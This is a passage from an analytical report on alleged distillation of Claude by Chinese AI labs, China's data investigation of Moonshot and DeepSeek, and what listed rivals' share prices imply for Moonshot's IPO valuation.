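None of the six companies answered requests for comment. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The next day, foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed that development to China's own technological efforts and to open cooperation, and asked the United States to stop making false accusations, according to *媒体：中国调查深度求索与月之暗面数据安全问题* by the Russian state news agency Sputnik (2026). Mao was replying to the advisory, before Anthropic published the allegations about customer data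 that led to the CAC's investigation.

Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both pushed hard for the American investigation. The agencies probably relied on the two companies' records for much of the detail, so the advisory does not independently confirm what Anthropic had been alleging since February.

The agencies alleged that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, which also fits poorly with Anthropic's own account. Two days later, Anthropic mentioned only one distillation case involving Fable, an attempt that Zhipu abandoned. The agencies may have had evidence that Anthropic didn't publish, or they may have named the wrong model.

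### Anthropic's counts

Anthropic published its allegations on 10 September in a 154-page report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The report named seven Chinese companies, leaving out StepFun and adding Xiaomi and SenseTime. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day | Sending its own customers' queries to Claude |
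|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million | Not alleged |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 | Alleged |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 | Alleged |
| Zhipu | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 | Not alleged |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 | Alleged, from saved conversations |
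| MiniMax | No count | | | Not alleged |
| SenseTime | No count | | | Not alleged |

DeepSeek's daily average was more than three times Moonshot's, but the two-week window may have been unusually busy. The counts are also a poor measure of how much training data each company obtained. For example, Anthropic attributed over 3 million exchanges during ten days in June to Zhipu, but Zhipu used most of them to clean up material it had already collected.

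Anthropic gave no count of exchanges for MiniMax. It alleged that MiniMax secretly owns a company that resells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to MiniMax's own. Anthropic inferred from this that MiniMax set up the business to collect customers' exchanges for training. This is weaker evidence than a count would be, since a reseller could also exist just to make money.

Anthropic competes with these companies and has a commercial interest in showing that their progress depends on Claude. Outsiders have no obvious way to check the counts, because the records belong to Anthropic and the companies it accuses. But Anthropic published specific dates, numbers and examples, and inventing them would be risky because the accused companies could respond with their own records.

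For investors, the training allegation mainly raises doubts about how well these companies could keep up without American models. If Moonshot needs Claude's outputs to put out a major release every quarter, Anthropic could slow it down by making those outputs harder to train on, which Anthropic says it has begun to do. But K3 reportedly beat Fable 5 on some benchmarks, which copying alone would not easily achieve, so Moonshot's own research must account for a good part of K3's performance.

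### The customers' queries

Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' queries to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. It counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot in one ten-day period, or about 30,000 a day, which is roughly an eighth of Moonshot's average daily exchanges with Claude from May to July. DeepSeek allegedly selected customers who used its models through certain coding tools, including Anthropic's Claude Code.

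Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, attributes this practice to all seven companies, but Anthropic did not. Anthropic accused Xiaomi of a slightly different practice, saving customers' conversations with Xiaomi's own models and running them through Claude later. It did not accuse Alibaba, Zhipu, MiniMax or SenseTime of sending Claude the queries that customers had meant for the companies' own models.

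The examples Anthropic gave were bound to alarm Chinese officials. One Moonshot customer who, according to Anthropic, was probably linked to the Chinese military had uploaded surveillance data on one person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them outside military facilities. Another customer, an engineer at a large state-owned enterprise, had exposed internal code and working passwords from several major Chinese companies. DeepSeek's customers included a technology company employee who had shared the plans for the company's main AI programme, and engineers building a case management system for a city police force. Anthropic also described a contractor working with data from a Russian agency linked to the defence ministry.

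If these descriptions are accurate, the queries were exposed, because someone at Anthropic must have examined them, or summaries of them, to write the descriptions. It is less certain that every customer was unaware of the forwarding. Anthropic called it silent but acknowledged that it did not know whether Moonshot had notified its customers.

Training may not have been Moonshot's only motive. Anthropic alleged only that Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges. Sending requests elsewhere would also have eased Moonshot's shortage of computing power in July. Anthropic did not date the ten-day period, so it is unclear whether the two overlapped.

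### The CAC's investigation

Stan quotes Jing Yang, one of the two reporters who broke the story, as saying that the CAC summoned all seven companies but soon concentrated on Moonshot and DeepSeek because of the examples. Officials visited both companies' offices and questioned executives and staff to judge how serious the leak was, Sputnik reported in its summary of Western press coverage. They feared the companies had exposed military, police and business data to the United States. The Israeli news site ynet (2026) adds that the authorities were examining whether the companies had broken China's data transfer laws.

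This explains why Alibaba, with by far the largest count, was not the focus. The CAC polices data that leaves China, and Alibaba allegedly took answers from Claude without sending it customers' secrets. Xiaomi allegedly did send customers' data, but Anthropic's description mentioned no Chinese military or police material. *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* (Rahmoune, 2026) reports that other AI companies started their own audits, which suggests they did not think the risk was confined to two firms.

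By 22 September the CAC had not decided on a penalty, and neither company had commented publicly. No outcome appears to have been made public by early December.

Both companies have good reason to stay silent. If they denied to the CAC that customer data had gone to Claude, they would have to show that Anthropic's examples were wrong, while admitting it would strengthen the American case against them. The Chinese government has a similar problem, because a public finding against either company would confirm part of an accusation that its diplomats had dismissed. A private settlement with orders to change how the companies handle data would avoid this, though the officials' visits suggest the officials were taking the matter seriously.

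Investors do not seem to have expected the investigation to be disastrous for either company. After it became public, DeepSeek completed its second funding round at the valuation it had been discussing in September, with state-linked investors taking part. Moonshot's reported valuation was also unchanged in October. This is only modestly reassuring, because investors may have agreed the terms before 22 September, and state-linked investors don't necessarily know what another part of the government is planning.

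### Approval and penalties

The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), which must clear Moonshot's Hong Kong listing, would have little reason to hurry while the CAC was still investigating whether Moonshot had exposed military data. A delay of a few weeks could push the listing past its first-quarter target.

DeepSeek has more time, because it did not plan to apply before late 2026. But Shanghai's June guideline makes compliance with data rules a condition of listing. Even if DeepSeek used the standard with a revenue test instead, the exchange and the CSRC would have to decide whether an unresolved data case made it unsuitable for listing.

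On 6 July the CAC had announced the first results of an earlier, separate investigation involving Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Xiyu, MiniMax's Chinese operating company, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application* (2026). Zhipu signed its US$4 billion placing three days later, so a CAC case does not automatically prevent a company from selling shares. However, that investigation was largely about content moderation, and a placing by a listed company involves much less official review than an IPO.

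Fines would probably matter less than delay. China's Data Security Law caps fines for illegally sending important data abroad at 10 million yuan. The Personal Information Protection Law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's revenue. Even 50 million yuan (about US$7 million) is less than 0.05% of what DeepSeek raised in its second round.

The CAC can do more damage by ordering a company to withdraw a product, which Stan notes it can do without going to court. Losing Kimi in China for even a month would reduce Moonshot's revenue just as the company was trying to show investors how fast it was growing. DeepSeek has much more money relative to its sales and could wait longer, but a suspension would still leave a poor compliance record in its prospectus.

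### Disclosure

A prospectus has to describe a company's main risks, which clearly include a data investigation by a regulator that can withdraw its products. Because Moonshot filed confidentially, its account of the case may become public only weeks before trading starts. DeepSeek's private investors may also have to wait for its prospectus for a detailed account.

If, as Anthropic alleges, Moonshot charged customers for Kimi but gave them Claude's answers, some of its revenue depended on a competitor's product. The known number of requests is small for a company with ARR of over US$1 billion, but it covers only ten days. Investors would want to know how long the practice lasted, whether it has stopped, and what it would have cost Moonshot to answer the same requests on its own computers.

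They can at least check the quality of the model itself by having someone run K3's published weights outside Moonshot's service. If K3 performs as well there as it did in earlier tests, its scores in those tests cannot have come from Claude's answers.

### American sanctions and overseas customers

In the week after K3's release, the US Commerce Department was already investigating whether Moonshot and other Chinese developers had access to advanced American chips, according to Schwartz's *U.S. Investigates Chinese AI Companies’ Access to Chips Amid Moonshot Accusations*. An administration official told Schwartz that talks about adding Moonshot to the Entity List were preliminary. The September advisory gave supporters of listing Moonshot a more detailed case, but the US and China were about to hold talks on AI security, which may have made Washington more cautious about new sanctions.

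Zhipu went public while on the Entity List, which suggests that Moonshot could too if it were added. But Zhipu excluded US persons from its offer. Moonshot wants to raise several times as much as Zhipu did in January, so losing American buyers, and any foreign funds that avoid companies under US restrictions, would hurt it much more. DeepSeek is less exposed because it plans to sell shares mainly to mainland investors and uses many Huawei chips.

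Both companies have overseas customers they could lose. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in TechNews' *中國醞釀對 DeepSeek 和月之暗面 AI 模型收緊管控* (2026), cheap Chinese models had become popular with American businesses by July, and Beijing was considering tighter controls on Chinese AI technology. Either the American or the Chinese government could therefore put pressure on these sales.

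Anthropic alleged that many of the conversations that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi sent to Claude came through services popular in the United States and Europe. The conversations contained names, email addresses and company data from hundreds of people. A business that must tell its clients where their data goes could hardly keep using a supplier that passed that data to another company without permission.

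Customers who stop trusting Moonshot could still use K3 by running it themselves or buying access from another host. Moonshot would lose those sales, though it might still receive a licence payment if the host was large. Its sales would therefore fall more than the use of K3 would.

Moonshot's latest reported ARR is from August, before Anthropic published its allegations, so it cannot show whether customers have left since. Revenue for the last three months of 2026 would be much better evidence, but the accounts in Moonshot's prospectus may end before then.

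## October to December 2026: what the listed companies' shares imply for Moonshot's price

In the autumn of 2026, private investors valued Moonshot at about US$50 billion, or 50 times the ARR it had reportedly reached in August. Zhipu's shares had traded at a similar multiple that month. By 24 November, they had fallen about 70% from their early-September level. At Zhipu's new multiple, Moonshot would be worth about US$13 billion.

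### Share prices from September to early December

Zhipu was worth US$66 billion in early September, or about HK$1,110 a share, according to China Money Network. On 12 September the company agreed to place 21.97 million new shares at HK$714, according to 智通财经's *智谱(02513)拟配售最多2196.5万股新H股及发行本金总额为201.4亿元的可换股债券* (2026). Hong Kong's listing rules generally forbid a discount of 20% or more in such placings, so the shares must already have been trading below HK$893, a fall of about a fifth or more in around ten days.

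Both companies' shares were much lower by late October. On 22 October MiniMax closed at HK$160.70, below its offer price of HK$165 for the first time, according to 财新网's *MiniMax港股破发 市场为何重估AI模型公司？* (2026). Its shares had lost nearly half their value since late August, when they traded at about HK$312. Zhipu closed at HK$460.80 the same day, 东方财富网 reported.

On the morning of 24 November, Zhipu's shares rose as much as 15%, then lost the entire gain and were trading at HK$329.40 by 11:17, according to 每日经济新闻. MiniMax closed the next day at a record low of HK$87.40, 47% below its offer price and 93% below its March peak.

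MiniMax then recovered strongly, closing at about HK$156 on 4 December. That figure is calculated from the next session's price and percentage gain in 伊万 (2026), *大模型龙头，暴涨超18%*. Zhipu's recovery was less steady. Both shares rose more than 20% on the afternoon of 27 November, but Zhipu fell more than 10% on the morning of 2 December. On 4 December it gained 19% early in the day, then briefly traded below the previous close.

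No share split or bonus issue distorts these comparisons. The shares Zhipu placed were 4.50% of its total after the placing, which implies 488 million shares, the same number as in its monthly return for November. MiniMax had about 352 million shares in both October and December. Zhipu's Shanghai shares were not yet trading.

MiniMax's shares doubled on their first trading day, while Zhipu's gained 13%, but Zhipu has since done better. Investors who bought Zhipu at its offer price and held on had 2.8 times their money on 24 November, while MiniMax's IPO investors still had a small loss at the close on 4 December.

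### Why the shares fell

Zhipu's September fundraising probably accounts for part of the fall in its share price. The company sold HK$15.68 billion of shares and 20.14 billion yuan of interest-free convertible bonds due in 2027, according to 钛媒体's *智谱：完成配售新H股及发行201.4亿元零息可换股债券* (2026). The two sales raised about US$5 billion. Only two months earlier, Zhipu had raised US$4 billion, which it had expected to last until the end of 2027. Shareholders had good reason to wonder how fast the company was spending and how soon it would sell more shares.

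The causes of October's falls are better documented, at least for MiniMax. On 19 October it released its first new text model in more than four months, at a much lower price, and investors were unimpressed. Caixin's reporter attributed the fall below the offer price to the long wait for a highly capable model and to a worldwide drop in technology shares. In *MiniMax股价跌破IPO发行价，回吐自1月上市以来全部涨幅*, 凤凰AI研究院 (2026) also cites cheap new models from Chinese rivals, large price cuts by OpenAI and Anthropic, and MiniMax's high costs.

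The worldwide drop was probably the main cause of the fall on 22 October. Hong Kong's index of technology shares was down more than 4% that morning, according to 东方财富网's *MiniMax跌破发行价，盘中一度跌超7%* (2026), and Zhipu lost slightly more than MiniMax over the day. The price cuts matter more for the longer decline, because Zhipu's ability to raise prices had been one of the strongest arguments for its shares in the spring.

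The shares continued to slide despite good news for Zhipu. Amazon's Bedrock service, through which businesses use AI models from many developers, added GLM-5.3 in October and agreed to share revenue based on use, according to a headline in 第一财经's *智谱跌超3%* (2026). Zhipu's shares rose about 5% on the day, but both its shares and MiniMax's lost more than 10% on 15 October.

Market reporters gave no cause for the falls of 16 November, 25 November or 2 December. The pattern of trading offers some clues:

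- Zhipu and MiniMax fell together each time, which points to a shared cause. On 16 November Zhipu was down more than 11% in early trading and MiniMax more than 15%. On the 25th Zhipu was down more than 11% at one point, and MiniMax closed 13.8% lower.
- Chip designers were falling too. On 23 November GigaDevice lost 5.5% and Biren 4.5% in early trading, according to 钛媒体's *港股人工智能股多数走弱，MINIMAX跌超7%*.
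- Mainland investors were not the ones driving MiniMax down. They bought HK$596 million more of its shares than they sold over the three trading days to 18 November, while the price fell 20.5%. The sellers were therefore in Hong Kong or abroad, and may have included early investors whose lock-ups had ended.

These clues fit a general retreat from AI shares better than bad news about either company. 证券时报's *MiniMax股价冲高回落，新一代大模型M4完成国产芯片推理部署* attributes MiniMax's decline since June to the end of lock-ups, larger losses, stronger competition and a shortage of computing power.

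The December rebound supports the last two of those explanations. On 3 December MiniMax released M4, a model with 2.74 trillion parameters, more than six times as many as M3. By MiniMax's account, M4 beat every other Chinese open-weight model on 27 of 30 tests but still trailed the best closed models from abroad, according to 财新网's *MiniMax 2.74万亿大参数模型终发布 股价一度大涨48%* (2026). MiniMax had also adapted M4 to run on Huawei and Alibaba chips, which eased worries about computing supply. The adaptation covers answering customers' requests, not training, according to 每日经济新闻's *股价大涨超40%！MiniMax，重磅发布* (2026).

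MiniMax's shares rose as much as 48% on 4 December but kept only part of the gain. Investors traded more than HK$14 billion of them that day, about a quarter of the company's value. Some of the buying was unrelated to M4, because MiniMax was due to join the Hang Seng China Enterprises Index on 7 December and funds that track the index had to own the shares by then. The price had also risen more than 14% during trading on 3 December, before M4's release.

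### Results for the first half of 2026

Share prices fell despite rising sales. Zhipu's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 954 million yuan (US$142 million), five times as much as a year earlier. MiniMax's rose 283% to US$117 million, more than its revenue for all of 2025.

MiniMax's revenue from developers and companies was US$73.9 million, eight times as much as a year before and 63% of the total, Huxiu reported. Revenue from consumer products about doubled to US$42.6 million. When investors bought shares in January, MiniMax was a consumer app company with a small developer business. By August, about 80% of its ARR came from business customers.

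While MiniMax grew, its gross margin fell to 17.8%, from 33.5% a year earlier, and its adjusted loss more than doubled to US$293 million. Huxiu attributes the lower margin to cheap subscription plans for developers and the price war. MiniMax spent US$297 million on research, 2.5 times its revenue. Its net loss narrowed by 11%, but only because of the accounting entry for preferred shares that had inflated its earlier losses.

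Zhipu and MiniMax both reported much higher ARR for August than their first-half revenue would suggest. Zhipu's US$1.6 billion is about 890 million yuan a month, nearly as much as its revenue for the whole first half. MiniMax reported more than US$800 million, while analysts had expected US$600 million.

MiniMax calculates its ARR by multiplying one week's income by 52, instead of one month's by 12. Huxiu notes that a promotion or a popular new feature can distort a single week. MiniMax's revenue grew 82% from the first quarter to the second, which puts the second quarter at about US$75 million, or US$300 million a year. Another quarter of growth at that pace would bring the annual rate to about US$550 million. The August figure therefore reflects either a sharp acceleration or an unusually good week. Investors will be able to tell which from revenue for the second half.

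### The revenue multiples compared

The table divides each company's value by its revenue for the year to June 2026 and by its ARR for August. It converts currencies at HK$7.81 and 6.7 yuan to the US dollar. The Moonshot figures come from press reports.

| Company and date | Value (US$ billion) | Revenue, year to June (US$ million) | August ARR (US$ billion) | Value divided by revenue | Value divided by ARR |
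|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, early September | 66 | 222 | 1.6 | 297 | 41 |
| Zhipu, 22 October | 28.8 | 222 | 1.6 | 130 | 18 |
| Zhipu, 24 November | 20.6 | 222 | 1.6 | 93 | 13 |
| MiniMax, 27 August | 14.1 | 165 | 0.8 | 85 | 18 |
| MiniMax, 22 October | 7.3 | 165 | 0.8 | 44 | 9 |
| MiniMax, 25 November | 3.9 | 165 | 0.8 | 24 | 5 |
| MiniMax, 4 December | 7.0 | 165 | 0.8 | 43 | 9 |
| Moonshot, August to October | 50 | Unpublished | 1.0 | Unknown | 50 |

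Moonshot's multiple is much higher when calculated with older revenue figures. Its US$50 billion valuation is 167 times June's ARR of US$300 million, but that compares a price agreed after Kimi K3 with revenue from before it. The valuation is about 50 times August's ARR of just over US$1 billion. If Moonshot reaches its ARR target of US$2 billion by the end of the year, the multiple will fall to 25 at an unchanged valuation.

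The listed companies' multiples have a similar problem, because their ARR is three months older than the latest share prices. If their sales have grown since August, their true multiples are lower than those in the table. It is hard to estimate how much lower, because the price war means a developer can serve far more requests and earn little more.

All three companies look more expensive when measured by revenue. Zhipu was still worth 93 times its revenue on 24 November, not far below the 101 times at which it sold shares in January. Moonshot probably took in little more than US$100 million in the first half of 2026, so on its accounts to June it would look far more expensive than Zhipu. Its bankers will therefore want investors to look at ARR or forecasts for 2027.

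### Valuing Moonshot from its listed rivals

Banks usually start by choosing listed companies with a similar business. They divide each company's value by its revenue, often the revenue analysts expect for the next year, and apply the resulting multiples to the new company's revenue forecast. They then adjust for differences in growth, profit margins and risk, and apply a discount, commonly 10% to 15%, to give investors a reason to buy the new shares instead of those already trading. They talk to large investors to find out whether the result is realistic.

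Moonshot's banks can use Zhipu and MiniMax as benchmarks, whereas those two companies' banks had no listed model developer to compare them with in January. The next table applies Zhipu's and MiniMax's ARR multiples to Moonshot, before any IPO discount.

| Multiple applied | Moonshot's value with ARR of US$1 billion | With ARR of US$2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, early September | US$41 billion | US$82 billion |
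| Zhipu, 24 November | US$13 billion | US$26 billion |
| MiniMax, 25 November | US$5 billion | US$10 billion |
| MiniMax, 4 December | US$9 billion | US$18 billion |

A valuation of US$50 billion was reasonable when Moonshot first asked for it. On 14 August, at around HK$1,310 a share, Zhipu was worth about US$78 billion, or 49 times its August ARR. Investors who paid 50 times ARR for Moonshot were paying almost the same multiple. Three months later, they could buy Zhipu at about a quarter of that multiple and sell the shares at any time. To justify US$50 billion at Zhipu's November multiple, Moonshot would need ARR of about US$3.9 billion, nearly twice its year-end target.

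Moonshot can argue for a higher multiple than Zhipu's. Its ARR grew about tenfold between early March and August, while Zhipu's grew a little over sixfold over roughly the same period. Customers paid more for K3 than for other Chinese models, and Moonshot still had more demand than it could serve. If the talks with American cloud companies succeed, licence income could also give it better margins. Zhipu's agreement with Amazon makes such a deal more plausible, because Zhipu is on the US Entity List and Moonshot was not when it began the talks. But the agreement also means K3 would compete with GLM-5.3 on the same service.

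These advantages could well justify twice Zhipu's multiple, but four times is much harder to justify, particularly while a data investigation is unresolved. MiniMax's M4 also threatens Moonshot's position as the leading Chinese developer of open-weight models, much as K3 threatened Zhipu's in July. MiniMax charges foreign customers US$0.80 per million input tokens and US$3.10 per million output tokens for M4, and plans to publish the model's weights within weeks. In tests by the research firm SemiAnalysis, each Huawei chip running M4 produced several times as much output as an Nvidia GB300 running Moonshot's Kimi K3.1. If those results hold in ordinary use, MiniMax could afford to keep its prices low.

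### Hong Kong's new listings and Anthropic's IPO

Moonshot's bankers can also point to Kitson's October report that AI listings in Hong Kong were raising unprecedented amounts. This shows that the city can handle large technology offers, but the volume of offers is a poor guide to price. Companies hurry to list when investors are paying high prices, so volume can stay high for months after valuations start to fall. Each new listing also competes with Moonshot for the same investors' money.

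Anthropic's IPO on 19 November allows a comparison with a much stronger company. Anthropic sold about US$81 billion of shares at US$83 each, the largest IPO on record, and ended its first day worth roughly US$1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Thomas Terrats wrote in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026) that the shares fell below the offer price within a week. By 4 December they were about 45% above it.

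Anthropic's shares were weak in the same week that MiniMax's hit a record low, and both had rebounded by 4 December. This is further evidence that investors' feelings about AI in general drove much of the trading in late November, so a valuation of Moonshot based on that week's share prices may understate what it could get in a calmer week.

The level of Anthropic's valuation is a less useful guide to Moonshot's price. Huxiu put it at 22 times ARR in June, before the IPO, and the same multiple would make Moonshot worth US$22 billion. But Anthropic is many times larger, can buy the best American chips and sells its shares to American funds that may be unable to buy Moonshot's. Moonshot would need to grow much faster than Anthropic to justify the same multiple, let alone one more than twice as high.

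### How much the earlier listings help Moonshot

The January IPOs and the sales that followed are good evidence that Moonshot can raise the money it wants. After listing, Zhipu and MiniMax together sold about HK$87 billion (US$11 billion) of new shares and convertible bonds, more than twice the largest figure reported for Moonshot's offer. Investors bought Zhipu's new shares in September even though the price had fallen about 70% from its June peak. MiniMax's rebound suggests that buyers return quickly when a developer releases a strong model.

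The same sales make it harder for Moonshot to ask for US$50 billion, because the buyers lost so much and Moonshot's banks will probably approach many of the same funds. On 24 November, investors in Zhipu's July placing were down 79%, and those who bought in September were down 54%. Their combined loss was about HK$33 billion (US$4.3 billion) if they had kept all the shares. MiniMax's placing investors were down 42% on 4 December.

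Moonshot will also be less scarce than Zhipu and MiniMax were in January, when they were the only two listed model developers. By 2027 investors may also be able to buy shares in DeepSeek in Shanghai and Anthropic in New York. Zhipu's and MiniMax's shares both fell as Moonshot approached its listing, even though sales were growing, as expected if scarcity had been holding up their prices. Zhipu's ARR rose from US$250 million in March to US$1.6 billion in August, yet its shares on 24 November cost less than half as much as at the end of March.

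This fits the scarcity explanation but does not prove it. The price war, the new share sales and the worldwide fall in technology shares happened in the same months, and any of them could have lowered a company's share price even as its sales grew. Zhipu's multiple was also so high in the spring that it was very unlikely to last.

The supply of shares could be a more immediate problem. About 178 million of Zhipu's H shares come out of lock-up in January 2027, just before Moonshot hopes to list. At HK$329.40 they would be worth about US$7.5 billion, more than Moonshot's offer. Zhipu and MiniMax must also repay about HK$30 billion of convertible bonds in 2027 unless their shares recover enough for holders to convert. Either company might sell more shares to raise the cash.

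On balance, the earlier listings help Moonshot sell shares but no longer support a price of US$50 billion. A lower price would not prevent the IPO. If investors valued Moonshot at US$20 billion before the offer, it could still raise US$3 billion by selling 13% of the enlarged company, compared with 5.7% at US$50 billion. Investors in its latest private round would have the most to lose, because they would start with a paper loss of 60% and could not sell for a year.

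Those investors therefore have reason to prefer a delay, and Moonshot probably has enough cash to wait after its recent funding rounds. A delay would let the company show several months of audited K3 revenue, which would be more persuasive than an ARR figure from the month after launch. But it would also give competitors time to release better models, and recent leads among Chinese developers have lasted weeks or months.
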